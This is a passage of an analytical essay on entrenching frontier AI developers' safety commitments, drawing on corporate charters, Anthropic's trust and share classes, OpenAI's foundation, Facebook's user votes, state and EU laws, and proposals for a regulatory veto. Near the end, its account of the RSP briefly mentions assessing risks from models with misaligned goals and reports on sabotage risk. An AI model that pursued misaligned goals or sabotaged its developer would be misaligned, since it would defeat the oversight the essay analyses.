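A policy, such as a safety framework, is the weakest of the locks inside a company. Section 141 of Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge of the company's business, so the board can adopt a policy at one meeting and repeal it at the next.

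Bylaws are a company's internal rules on matters such as meetings and elections. Shareholders can amend them, but the charter can give the board the same power, and usually does. Bylaws are also a poor place for a promise about what the company will do. In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), a union's pension fund proposed a bylaw that would have made a software company reimburse shareholders who got their own candidates onto the board. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the bylaw would be unlawful because it would force directors to pay even when their duties to the company required them to refuse. A court could reject a bylaw against releasing a dangerous model for the same reason. The Delaware court added that shareholders could seek the reimbursement rule through the charter instead.

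The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the document that creates the company. To amend it, the board must first propose the change, and the holders of a majority of all outstanding votes must then approve it. Unvoted shares therefore count against the amendment. Shareholders, like Irish voters, cannot start the process themselves.

A charter can require more than a majority vote. Under Section 242(b)(4) of Delaware's corporation law, if a charter requires a greater vote than the law does, only the same greater vote can alter or repeal that requirement. A similar rule in Ireland would have stopped the kind of extension that its parliament voted itself in 1929.

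A voting threshold is safer in a company's own charter than in state law. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Delaware once required two thirds of the votes to give up this status, but its legislature removed that requirement in 2020. An ordinary majority is now enough unless the company's charter requires more.

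### A commitment that takes 75 per cent to weaken

Suppose that Larkfield, an imaginary developer, commits in its charter not to release a model above a named capability threshold until an outside reviewer confirms that the safeguards work. The board may strengthen this commitment on its own, but weakening it takes 75 per cent of all votes and the consent of a trust with no financial stake in the company. Larkfield has 1,000 votes, so a group with more than 250 can block any attempt to weaken the commitment.

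| Holder | Votes | Can it block a weakening alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, voting together | 380 | Yes |
| Cloud-computing partner | 270 | Yes |
| Venture capital funds | 150 | No, but they can with the employees |
| Employees | 120 | No, but they can with the funds |
| Public shareholders | 80 | No |
| Trust | None | Yes, by withholding consent |

The founders and the cloud partner have 650 votes between them, which is more than enough for an ordinary amendment but 100 short of the 750 they need here. They could reach 750 with either the employees' or the funds' votes, but not with only the public's 80.

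The 75 per cent threshold is weaker protection than it looks, because all of these shareholders stand to profit if Larkfield can sell a model that its charter now keeps off the market. A supermajority requirement gives little protection when shareholders want the same thing, just as a two-thirds threshold in the Dáil would not have stopped the amendments of March 2024. The trust is the only holder in the table that can refuse without losing money, so its consent probably matters more than the threshold.

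Larkfield's lawyers would have to close several loopholes in the clause. The board could issue 100 new shares to a friendly investor, which would cut the cloud partner's share of the vote to 270 out of 1,100, or 24.5 per cent, and end its power to block. Shareholders might also try to abolish the trust's veto. Larkfield can prevent this by attaching the veto to a special share that the trust holds, because section 242(b)(2) gives a class of shares its own vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights.

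Less obviously, Larkfield could merge into a shell company whose charter does not contain the commitment, which normally needs only a majority vote. Delaware's courts have read protective clauses narrowly in mergers. In a 1998 case, Avatex's preferred shareholders kept their veto because their clause expressly covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Shareholders whose clause lacked those words had lost their veto in an earlier case.

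The easiest mistake would be to entrench the duty to follow a safety framework but not the framework itself. If Larkfield's charter said only that the company must follow "its safety framework, as the board may amend it", the 75 per cent threshold would protect that sentence, but the board could still rewrite every commitment in the framework.

A commitment in the charter is easier to enforce than a policy. A shareholder can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, to stop a board from breaching the charter, and in principle one share is enough. Suing directors for neglecting a public benefit corporation's general purpose takes more: 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A member of the public without shares cannot bring either case, whereas Raymond Crotty was able to sue in Ireland simply as a citizen.

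### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

In October 2026, Anthropic described its voting structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US companies file before selling shares to the public. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The structure splits control between two shares, neither of which carries a right to profits. The LTBT holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold the Class F share through a jointly owned company, and that share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Class T share has no vote on those matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular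 AI, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, the trust also has no authority over daily management or strategy.

The trust therefore affects the RSP mainly through the directors it picks, since Anthropic only has to consult the trust before the board changes the policy. A board the trust had chosen carefully could refuse to weaken the policy and could replace a chief executive who ignored it. But directors may disagree with the trust once in office, and the trust would have to remove them to get its way.

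The trust also lacked a working majority on the board in the weeks before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the charter as it stood in early October, counts seven board seats, four of them for the trust to fill. One of the four had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under that charter the chief executive could normally break a tie, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the two groups had split over a change to the RSP. The trust could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

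The founders' share matters more for any attempt to put a safety commitment in the charter. Issuing new shares does not dilute it, and it lapses only if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days. If a majority of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportion as those of Class A, the shares sold to the public. Otherwise, Anthropic warns in the filing, Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are also directors and run the company. If an ordinary majority could repeal a charter clause, repeal would therefore require the founders' agreement and very little else from shareholders.

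A threshold of 75 per cent would change that. The founders would need another 24.9 percentage points from the 49.9 per cent that belongs to Class A, or almost exactly half of those votes. Some of those votes would be their own, because each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, whose figures imply that the seven own roughly a tenth of the company. They have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, but a donor can sometimes keep the right to vote donated shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the contracts filed with the S-1 include two irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to charities.

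### Who can change the trust

The charter that loops examined had no clause letting other shareholders override the LTBT. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several share classes. So loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, the private contract that governs the trustees. Article 50 of the 1922 Irish constitution had the same problem. A company can fully protect the trust's share and still leave the trust exposed if someone else can rewrite the rules about who the trustees are and what they may do.

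When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. It said it wanted these provisions because the trust was an experiment, but it did not publish the thresholds. The trust agreement became public only with the share filing, and Rijo lists it among the filing's exhibits.

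Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on limited matters, including a check on the trust's choice of directors. The trust fills four board seats, one of which is "designated." If the trust appoints someone to that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage.

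Involving employees is reasonable. Trustees choose their own successors, so without some check a few people could take the company in a strange direction and nobody could remove them. Employees also understand the technology, and many joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety. But they are a weak source of outside consent, because the company hires them, pays them and can dismiss them, and they lose their voting stock if they join a competitor.

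OpenAI's experience suggests that staff may side with management in a crisis. Its board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and did so on 17 November 2023. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that Altman was back four days later after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left. This is only one case, and OpenAI's directors had explained themselves badly. But it shows that a guardian with full legal power can lose to a workforce that sides with management, and at Anthropic the workforce also has a formal vote.

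The trustees' likely appointments also matter. Anthropic says the LTBT should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. He also expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, which would make the choice of trustees far more important.

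### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities. This gave unusual leverage over OpenAI to the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it operated. When OpenAI wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, it needed both of them not to object.

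Two state attorneys general agreed to OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, on conditions. Kathy Jennings of Delaware set out hers in a statement of no objection, and Rob Bonta of California signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new corporation, slightly less than Microsoft. It also received special shares that let it appoint the corporation's directors and replace them at any time, so its control does not depend on how much of the company it owns.

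The undertakings go further than Anthropic's structure in two ways. On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which a public benefit corporation's directors must normally weigh. And the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards or halt a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee could still do this if OpenAI's leadership had just loosened the thresholds, because it does not have to find a breach of the framework first.

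The weakness is that almost all the foundation's directors, including Altman, were also directors of the corporation at the time of the agreement. A director who has approved a release for the corporation is unlikely to block it for the foundation. The attorneys general only partly addressed this. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, may observe the corporation's board but not sit on it, and the foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter, were not also on the corporation's board.

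OpenAI also promised Delaware advance notice of significant changes in its governance. This notice duty is more useful than most because Delaware can take the company to court, which also makes the promises hard to revise quietly. But OpenAI made the promises when it needed something from the officials, and a developer that started as an ordinary company would not be in that position.

### Ben & Jerry's and its owner

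A contract is another kind of lock, because one party cannot change it alone. Since 2024, Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to promise a shareholder that it will not take certain actions without a named person's consent. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is an example of what can happen to such an arrangement when the two sides fall into dispute.

The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 for $326 million. Under the merger agreement, Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board with primary responsibility for its social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. Most of the directors were independent of Unilever and chose their own successors, much as Anthropic's trustees do.

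The arrangement lasted two decades without a serious public break. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever disliked the decision, and in June 2022 it sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, which could keep selling there. The independent board sued a few days later. It argued that the decision concerned the social mission and so belonged to the board, while Unilever regarded the sale as an operational matter.

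A federal judge in New York refused to block the sale that August, finding that the board had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The parties settled in December, and the licensee kept the business. In 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by stopping it from speaking publicly in support of Palestinians. In 2025 the board accused Unilever of removing the subsidiary's chief executive without the consultation that the merger agreement required.

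Unilever spun off its ice-cream business that December as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner limited directors to nine years, which made the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two other members ineligible to continue. Mittal had opposed Magnum's efforts to remove her.

The contract gave the board standing to sue, which led to a settlement, and it made every dispute public. But Unilever ran the business, so it could act first and leave the board to seek a remedy afterwards. The Irish Supreme Court avoided that problem in *Crotty* by ruling before the government ratified the treaty. A guardian of an AI company's safety commitments would need the power to stop a release before it happened, because a court cannot recall a model's weights once the developer has published them.

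The line between "social mission" and "operations" at Ben & Jerry's would also be hard to draw at an AI company, because managers could describe almost any decision about testing or release as a product decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is better placed than Ben & Jerry's independent board in one way, since it elects most of the directors who oversee those managers and does not have to sue them.

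### People and text

Most of these locks protect control over who runs the company. Anthropic has entrenched the LTBT's power to elect directors and the founders' power to outvote other shareholders. OpenAI has entrenched its foundation's power to appoint a board, and adds a committee that can stop a release. Anthropic's charter also entrenches its purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", but a board could defend nearly any version of the RSP as consistent with that. According to loops, the charter also required the company to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model. That is closer to a safety rule, though it gives the trust only a warning.

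A good argument for entrenching people is that they can respond to dangers nobody foresaw when drafting a text. Ireland relies on people too, since its voters can approve any amendment they like. But Irish voters decide on the wording themselves, while the LTBT chooses the directors who decide on it. If the trust objected to a revision of the RSP, it would have to persuade or replace those directors, possibly after the revision had taken effect.

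Anthropic could close this gap without freezing the policy. Its charter could let the board write and revise the RSP but require the trust's consent for any change that weakens it. Delaware law allows a charter to restrict the board's powers in this way. The board would have to propose the amendment, and the founders' 50.1 per cent would ordinarily be enough to pass it. If the clause also required 75 per cent of the votes for its own repeal, the founders could not later remove it alone.

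## Consent from outside the company

A trust's veto over changes to a safety framework would depend on the company's own charter, which shareholders can amend if enough of them agree. Irish voters have a more secure veto, because the government did not choose them and cannot abolish their veto without a referendum. The closest corporate precedent for the Irish rule is probably Facebook, which let users vote on policy changes between 2009 and 2012.

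### Facebook's user votes

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of service without announcing it, and many users objected that the company was claiming permanent rights over what they posted. *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012), by the American privacy group EPIC, reports that Facebook backed down after 150,000 users formed a protest group. Facebook (2009) then announced that users could comment on future policy changes and, if enough users were interested, vote on them. The system did not cover decisions about products.

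Facebook held a user vote on a proposal if it drew more than 7,000 comments. The result was binding if more than 30 per cent of active registered users took part and advisory otherwise (EPIC, *Facebook Users Force Vote on Privacy Changes*, 2012).

Users voted three times, and turnout never came close to 30 per cent. In 2009 most voters supported the new documents, and Facebook adopted them although the result was not binding, according to ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* (2009). In June 2012 a large majority voted to keep the existing policies, and Facebook replaced them anyway (the Benton Institute's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote* gives the figures). The same thing happened that December, according to *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012) by Schrage, a Facebook vice-president.

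| Vote | Votes cast | Majority | Users | Votes needed to bind Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Over 600,000 | 74% for the new documents | 200 million | About 60 million |
| June 2012 | 342,632 | 87% for the old documents | Over 900 million | Over 270 million |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | 88% for the old documents | Over 1 billion | Over 300 million |

The December proposal included ending the votes. According to Consumer Watchdog, a consumer group, the voting rule was a clause of Facebook's Statement of Rights and Responsibilities, one of the documents it protected. Facebook therefore had to let users vote on whether to abolish the rule, whereas the Irish parliament repealed the right of petition in 1928 without a popular vote. But blocking Facebook's change would have required about 300 million people to vote, some 450 times as many as did, and more than half of them to vote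 against it.

The Irish rule sets no minimum turnout, so under it the 589,141 users who voted to keep the old documents would have defeated the 79,731 who voted against, and the voting system would have survived. Turnout for Ireland's 1979 amendment on university seats in the Seanad was under 29 per cent, so under Facebook's turnout threshold the result would only have been advisory.

A turnout rule can protect either side, depending on what happens when too few people vote. Under Article 50 of the 1922 Irish constitution, a low turnout would have left the old text in place. At Facebook, a low turnout left the decision to the company. If Facebook had kept its 30 per cent threshold but used the 1922 Irish default, none of the three changes could have taken effect, including the one that users supported.

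There is a reasonable case for a turnout threshold. Without one, about 0.06 per cent of Facebook's billion users would have decided its policies, and those who voted were probably not typical. A company could avoid this by asking a representative sample of users instead of opening the ballot to everyone. But it can't reasonably set a threshold that no online vote is likely to reach and treat the missing votes as consent.

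Facebook also ran the ballot. Bonneau, Preibusch and colleagues (2009), in *Comments on Facebook's Proposed Governance Scheme*, called the system "democracy theatre" before the first vote. The Cambridge researchers pointed out that Facebook would decide which users counted as active, and could raise the number of votes required by counting people who had stopped using the site. The company would also write the options and could keep proposing a change until people tired of voting. During one of the 2012 votes, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Your voice, your vote* complained that Facebook was notifying only the 2 million people who followed its governance page. For the December vote, Schrage said, the company used emails and news feeds to encourage people to take part. In Ireland, an independent commission explains the proposal to voters, and the government may not spend public money to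 persuade them.

Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, argued that the 7,000-comment trigger had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. He also said that Facebook had outgrown the system and, as a listed company, now answered to regulators around the world. He had a point about the trigger, since one campaign group, Europe v. Facebook, had generated 30,000 comments on the German version of one proposal. But Facebook abolished the vote, when this problem was only a reason to change the trigger.

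Facebook kept a seven-day comment period, which required it to give notice of proposed changes and let people reply. The two votes in 2012 had changed nothing, but comments had achieved a little. In December of that year, Facebook clarified its proposals on privacy controls and on sharing data with its affiliates after hearing from users and regulators.

Even a fair ballot of users would work less well for a frontier developer than a referendum does for a state. Irish voters live under the constitution they vote on, but a safety framework is meant to protect everyone whom a biological weapon or a major cyberattack could harm, and many of them will never use the company's products. Users also benefit when the company releases a more capable model, so they might vote to relax a rule that delays one.

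### What the law requires when a framework changes

Governments represent people who are not customers, and several have passed laws on safety frameworks since 2025. None of the four sets of rules below lets anyone outside the company refuse a change.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | What a developer must do when it changes its framework | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Notice duty |
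| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | Notice duty |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Framework duties begin on 1 January 2028 | Probably much the same, since the law follows the other two | Notice duty, with a yearly audit |
| EU code of practice | In force for companies that sign it | Send the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a change log | Notice duty |

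California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It lets a developer apply a change at once and explain it up to 30 days later, whereas Irish voters get their 30 days before the vote. Anthropic's own policy is stricter than the California law because it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

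The duty applies only to a "material modification". The Act does not define that term, so the developer is the first to decide whether a change is important enough to explain.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of even the smallest company covered. A developer that expects to miss a commitment can also avoid the penalty by first amending the commitment and publishing a justification, as the notice duty requires. The law makes openly weakening a commitment more attractive than secretly breaking it, which is an improvement, but it doesn't discourage developers from weakening their commitments.

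The ban on false statements may help more with the weak form of the question, whether a company can loosen its commitments quietly. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. A change log that presented a serious weakening as a clarification might well break this rule. But the attorney general would have to show that the description was materially misleading, and the company could reply that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. An omission from a long list of changes would be harder to prosecute than an outright lie.

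New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's rule on changes almost word for word, but raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator, with which large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York.

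The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact people. Unlike an applicant for a licence, a developer does not have to show that its framework is any good. The office can write further rules on reporting and publication, and could require companies to send it their frameworks, but the Act does not give it the power to approve them.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as largely modelled on California's and New York's, apart from a requirement for independent audits. An outside auditor must check each year whether a large developer has complied, a requirement that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes has no equivalent in either state. An auditor can find that a company broke its framework, but that is different from deciding whether the company may rewrite it.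 Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers operate in all of them. If so, that standard requires only notice when a developer changes its framework.

The European Union comes closer to outside consent. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets companies voluntarily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter must keep its safety framework up to date and record how and why the framework changes. The company sends the full text to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, while the public may see only a summary.

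The AI Office cannot veto a revision. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties in the AI Act, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. A developer that weakened its framework too far could lose access to European customers, but only after the new text had taken effect. The company could also leave the code and try to show another way that it complies with the Act.

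### Proposals for a government veto

The US government has already held up releases without a law on frameworks. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that in June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI, a policy group that wants binding federal rules, criticizes the administration for acting on criteria it has not specified. This is a sort of outside consent, but officials can withdraw an objection as easily as a company can rewrite its policy, and nobody can check their decision against a published text.

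OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published that month, proposed a federal law building on the three state laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release and recommend safeguards, but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would make the final decision, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

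OpenAI also wrote that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one company. Its plan would give the public much better information about those decisions, but each company would still decide for itself.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that the evaluation would matter only if CAISI had enough staff to keep up with every release. She is also concerned about the order of events, because OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, but agreed ways of measuring some of those risks don't exist yet. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, SB 53's notice duty could disappear before anything replaced it.

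ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* goes much further, proposing that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every covered developer's framework. Government examiners would check that the framework met the standards and that the company followed it. The regulator could raise the standards at each review but could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. It could also add categories of risk, but only Congress could remove one.

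ARI's plan would limit what a developer could change but would not require permission for each change. Suppose the federal standard required safeguards that stop 90 per cent of attacks in a test, and a company had promised 99 per cent. The company could lower its promise to 90 without permission. Commitments that go beyond common practice, which are often the ones a company advertises, would be as easy to withdraw as they are now until the regulator required them of every developer.

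Senior officials could order a company to stop developing or using a model if it posed a danger that the standards had not anticipated. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials could therefore act before the damage was done, as the Irish courts did in *Crotty*, and a judge would soon review their decision.

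The whole scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That may help it pass, and it makes sense for a technology that changes so quickly. But the protection would end if Congress did nothing, whereas Ireland's constitutional protections stay in force until voters approve a change.

Anthropic has itself asked for a government veto. Khan reports that its June 2026 proposal would let the government block or reverse the deployment of models that failed its tests, much as aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. In his November essay on pacing the frontier, Dario Amodei proposed that the government also be able to block risky training, along with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

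A regulator with a veto over training could block a training run even if Anthropic's board had deleted a safety commitment. Amodei's plan would therefore deal with the danger more directly than a veto over wording. But officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, which is harder than comparing two versions of a policy.

### Would a veto entrench the largest firms?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The phrase means that a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. Established developers can afford lawyers, auditors and months of testing more easily than new competitors, so they may benefit from rules that burden everyone.

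Khan makes a more specific version of this argument about OpenAI's blueprint. She compares its audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches as it tries to join the leading companies. How much harm this does depends on where the law sets the threshold and who pays, and OpenAI specified neither. She also warns that a regulator free to update its own standards is open to influence from whichever company understands the technology best. She proposes using the ordinary American procedure for making binding rules, which requires an agency to consult the public and give reasons.

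Exemptions for smaller companies answer part of the objection. ARI would cover only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Most start-ups would be exempt, but a well-funded challenger, the company most likely to compete with Anthropic or OpenAI, would not.

The objection is much weaker against a rule that requires consent only when a company weakens its own published commitments. Such a rule would place no burden on a new competitor until it wanted to go back on a promise. But companies might promise less in the first place, because it would be harder to change their minds later. A minimum standard like ARI's would limit how little they could promise, but it would bring back some of the burdens that worry Sacks and Khan.

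### Who could refuse

Two other groups could take the voters' role. One is a citizens' assembly, a group of people, usually chosen at random to reflect the population, who hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland has used these assemblies to prepare for referendums. An assembly of 99 members and a chair spent five weekends on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017 and recommended changing the Eighth Amendment, which voters repealed in 2018. The Oireachtas did not have to follow the assembly's advice.

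An assembly would avoid Facebook's turnout problem, because a small random group can represent people who would never open a ballot email. Its members could sensibly decide how much risk the public should accept in return for a useful product. They would depend on witnesses for the technical facts, so someone other than the developer would have to choose the witnesses. An assembly would also be slow. If it took five months, it would take longer than Anthropic took in 2026 to put five versions of its RSP into effect, although it would need to consider only the changes that weakened the policy.

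Rival developers have the expertise that an assembly lacks. But a rival could block a sensible change to keep a competing product off the market, or two companies could approve each other's weaker rules. Companies that decide together when each may release a product would also risk breaking competition law. In its blueprint, OpenAI asks for "legal certainty" so that developers can share threat intelligence and testing methods, and giving rivals a veto would go much further.

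| Who would consent | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Independent of the company, but exposed to lobbying and political pressure | Strong on weapons and security; short of AI staff and access to models | Hours in an emergency, months for new standards | Needs a new law to block changes to a framework |
| Users | Good, if someone else runs the ballot | Low | About a week to vote | Depends on the company; Facebook's threshold made it useless |
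| Citizens' assembly | Good, if the company chooses neither members nor witnesses | Low at first, better after hearing evidence | Months | None in Ireland, where assemblies only advise |
| Rival developers | Poor, because they gain or lose from the decision | High | Potentially days | None, and competition law may forbid it |

A regulator is the most plausible choice for decisions that have to be quick and technical. A developer could not repeal a law that gave the regulator a veto over changes to the developer's safety framework, but Congress could do so with an ordinary Act. The veto would therefore protect the framework from the company, but not from a government that wanted the company to move faster.

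## When the developer controls both the text and the system

A regulator with a veto over changes to a safety framework could block every change to the text while the company's conduct gradually departed from it. Ireland has less of this problem because its laws are public and independent judges decide whether they are constitutional. A government can still benefit from a loose judicial reading or from parliament's failure to act, but it cannot settle a dispute by declaring that it has complied.

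A frontier developer writes and interprets its own safety framework, designs and runs the tests, keeps the results and operates the model. This is the main weakness of the comparison with Ireland, because even a text that nobody can change offers little protection if the company it restrains decides whether it applies.

### Three ways out of a costly commitment

A simple model illustrates the problem. Suppose that keeping a commitment would cost a developer an amount C, such as the profit it would lose by delaying a release. The developer has three ways to avoid that cost:

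- It can amend the framework, at a cost A in time, criticism and any votes it has to win.
- It can reinterpret the framework so that the commitment does not apply, at a cost R in lost trust.
- It can breach the commitment secretly. The expected cost is pF, where p is the chance that someone detects the breach and F is the penalty, including damage to the company's reputation.

A developer that cared only about costs would comply only if C were lower than each of A, R and pF. The table uses invented figures in millions of dollars, with C at 100 and F at 150.

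| Situation | A | R | p | pF | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company can amend freely | 5 | 20 | 20% | 30 | Amend, for 5 |
| Amendments need outside consent | 500 | 20 | 20% | 30 | Reinterpret, for 20 |
| An outsider also interprets the text | 500 | 300 | 20% | 30 | Breach, for 30 |
| Outsiders also inspect the evidence | 500 | 300 | 80% | 120 | Comply, for 100 |

Requiring outside consent makes an amendment a hundred times as expensive, but escaping the commitment costs the developer only 15 more than before. A larger penalty could replace the inspections in the last row, but it would have to exceed 500 if the chance of detection were 20 per cent. California's maximum fine of $1 million would make almost no difference on this scale, even if detection were certain.

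The burden can also grow. If the delayed model were worth 200 to the developer, the developer would choose a breach even with all the protections in the last row, because the expected cost would be only 120. Safeguards that work for an ordinary product may therefore fail for a model that would put the company far ahead of its rivals.

Real companies are less calculating than this. Some of their staff keep promises because they believe in them, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without being certain that Claude Opus 4 needed them. The three costs also affect one another. For example, a public vote on a framework would draw attention to its wording, which might make a strained interpretation more embarrassing.

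Companies already reinterpret their frameworks even though they could easily amend them. OpenAI interpreted its misalignment safeguards as not applying to GPT-5.3-Codex, and Google maintained that existing evaluations covered its updated Deep Think mode. Reinterpretation requires no board vote or change log entry. Making amendments harder would give companies another reason to reinterpret instead.

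### Four wordings of one threshold

Since version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a model has counted as "highly capable" only if it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and development (R&D). Anthropic's two commitments to delay development apply only to highly capable models, as does its duty to get outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report. The company can therefore narrow all three commitments by editing the threshold alone.

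| Version | What crosses the threshold | Anthropic's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Lower level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Upper level: AI advances by two years' worth of average 2018–2024 progress in one year. | To clarify which capabilities need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. | None specific to the threshold in the change log |
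| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as it would be without significant help from AI. | Readers could take the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed significantly. | A constant or slowing rate of progress should not count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

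In version 2.1, Anthropic set a number for the upper level. It estimated that the computing power used to train leading models had grown 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and that improvements after training contributed a factor of 3. Together, these give about 35-fold growth a year in "effective" computing power, or 1,225-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. An outsider could in principle estimate whether the industry had reached that figure, although developers keep much of the relevant information secret.

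Version 3.0 kept the idea of the upper level but dropped the lower one. Under version 2.1, a model at the lower level needed ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case". This was a written argument that identified the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. GovAI notes that Anthropic no longer commits to producing this case, though its Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis.

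Anthropic removed the lower level at an awkward time. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, it had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that level, but added that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgment was "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic did not use this uncertainty to avoid reporting on the risk of sabotage, however. It had already promised a report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement.

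Version 3.1 settled a real ambiguity. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, because researchers also need computing power and time for experiments. But Anthropic also changed the baseline from the historical rate of progress to the rate in a world where AI had not helped much, which nobody can observe. On its website, the company called the edit a clarification that did not significantly change the policy's substance, but in the change log it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold to reflect what it had meant.

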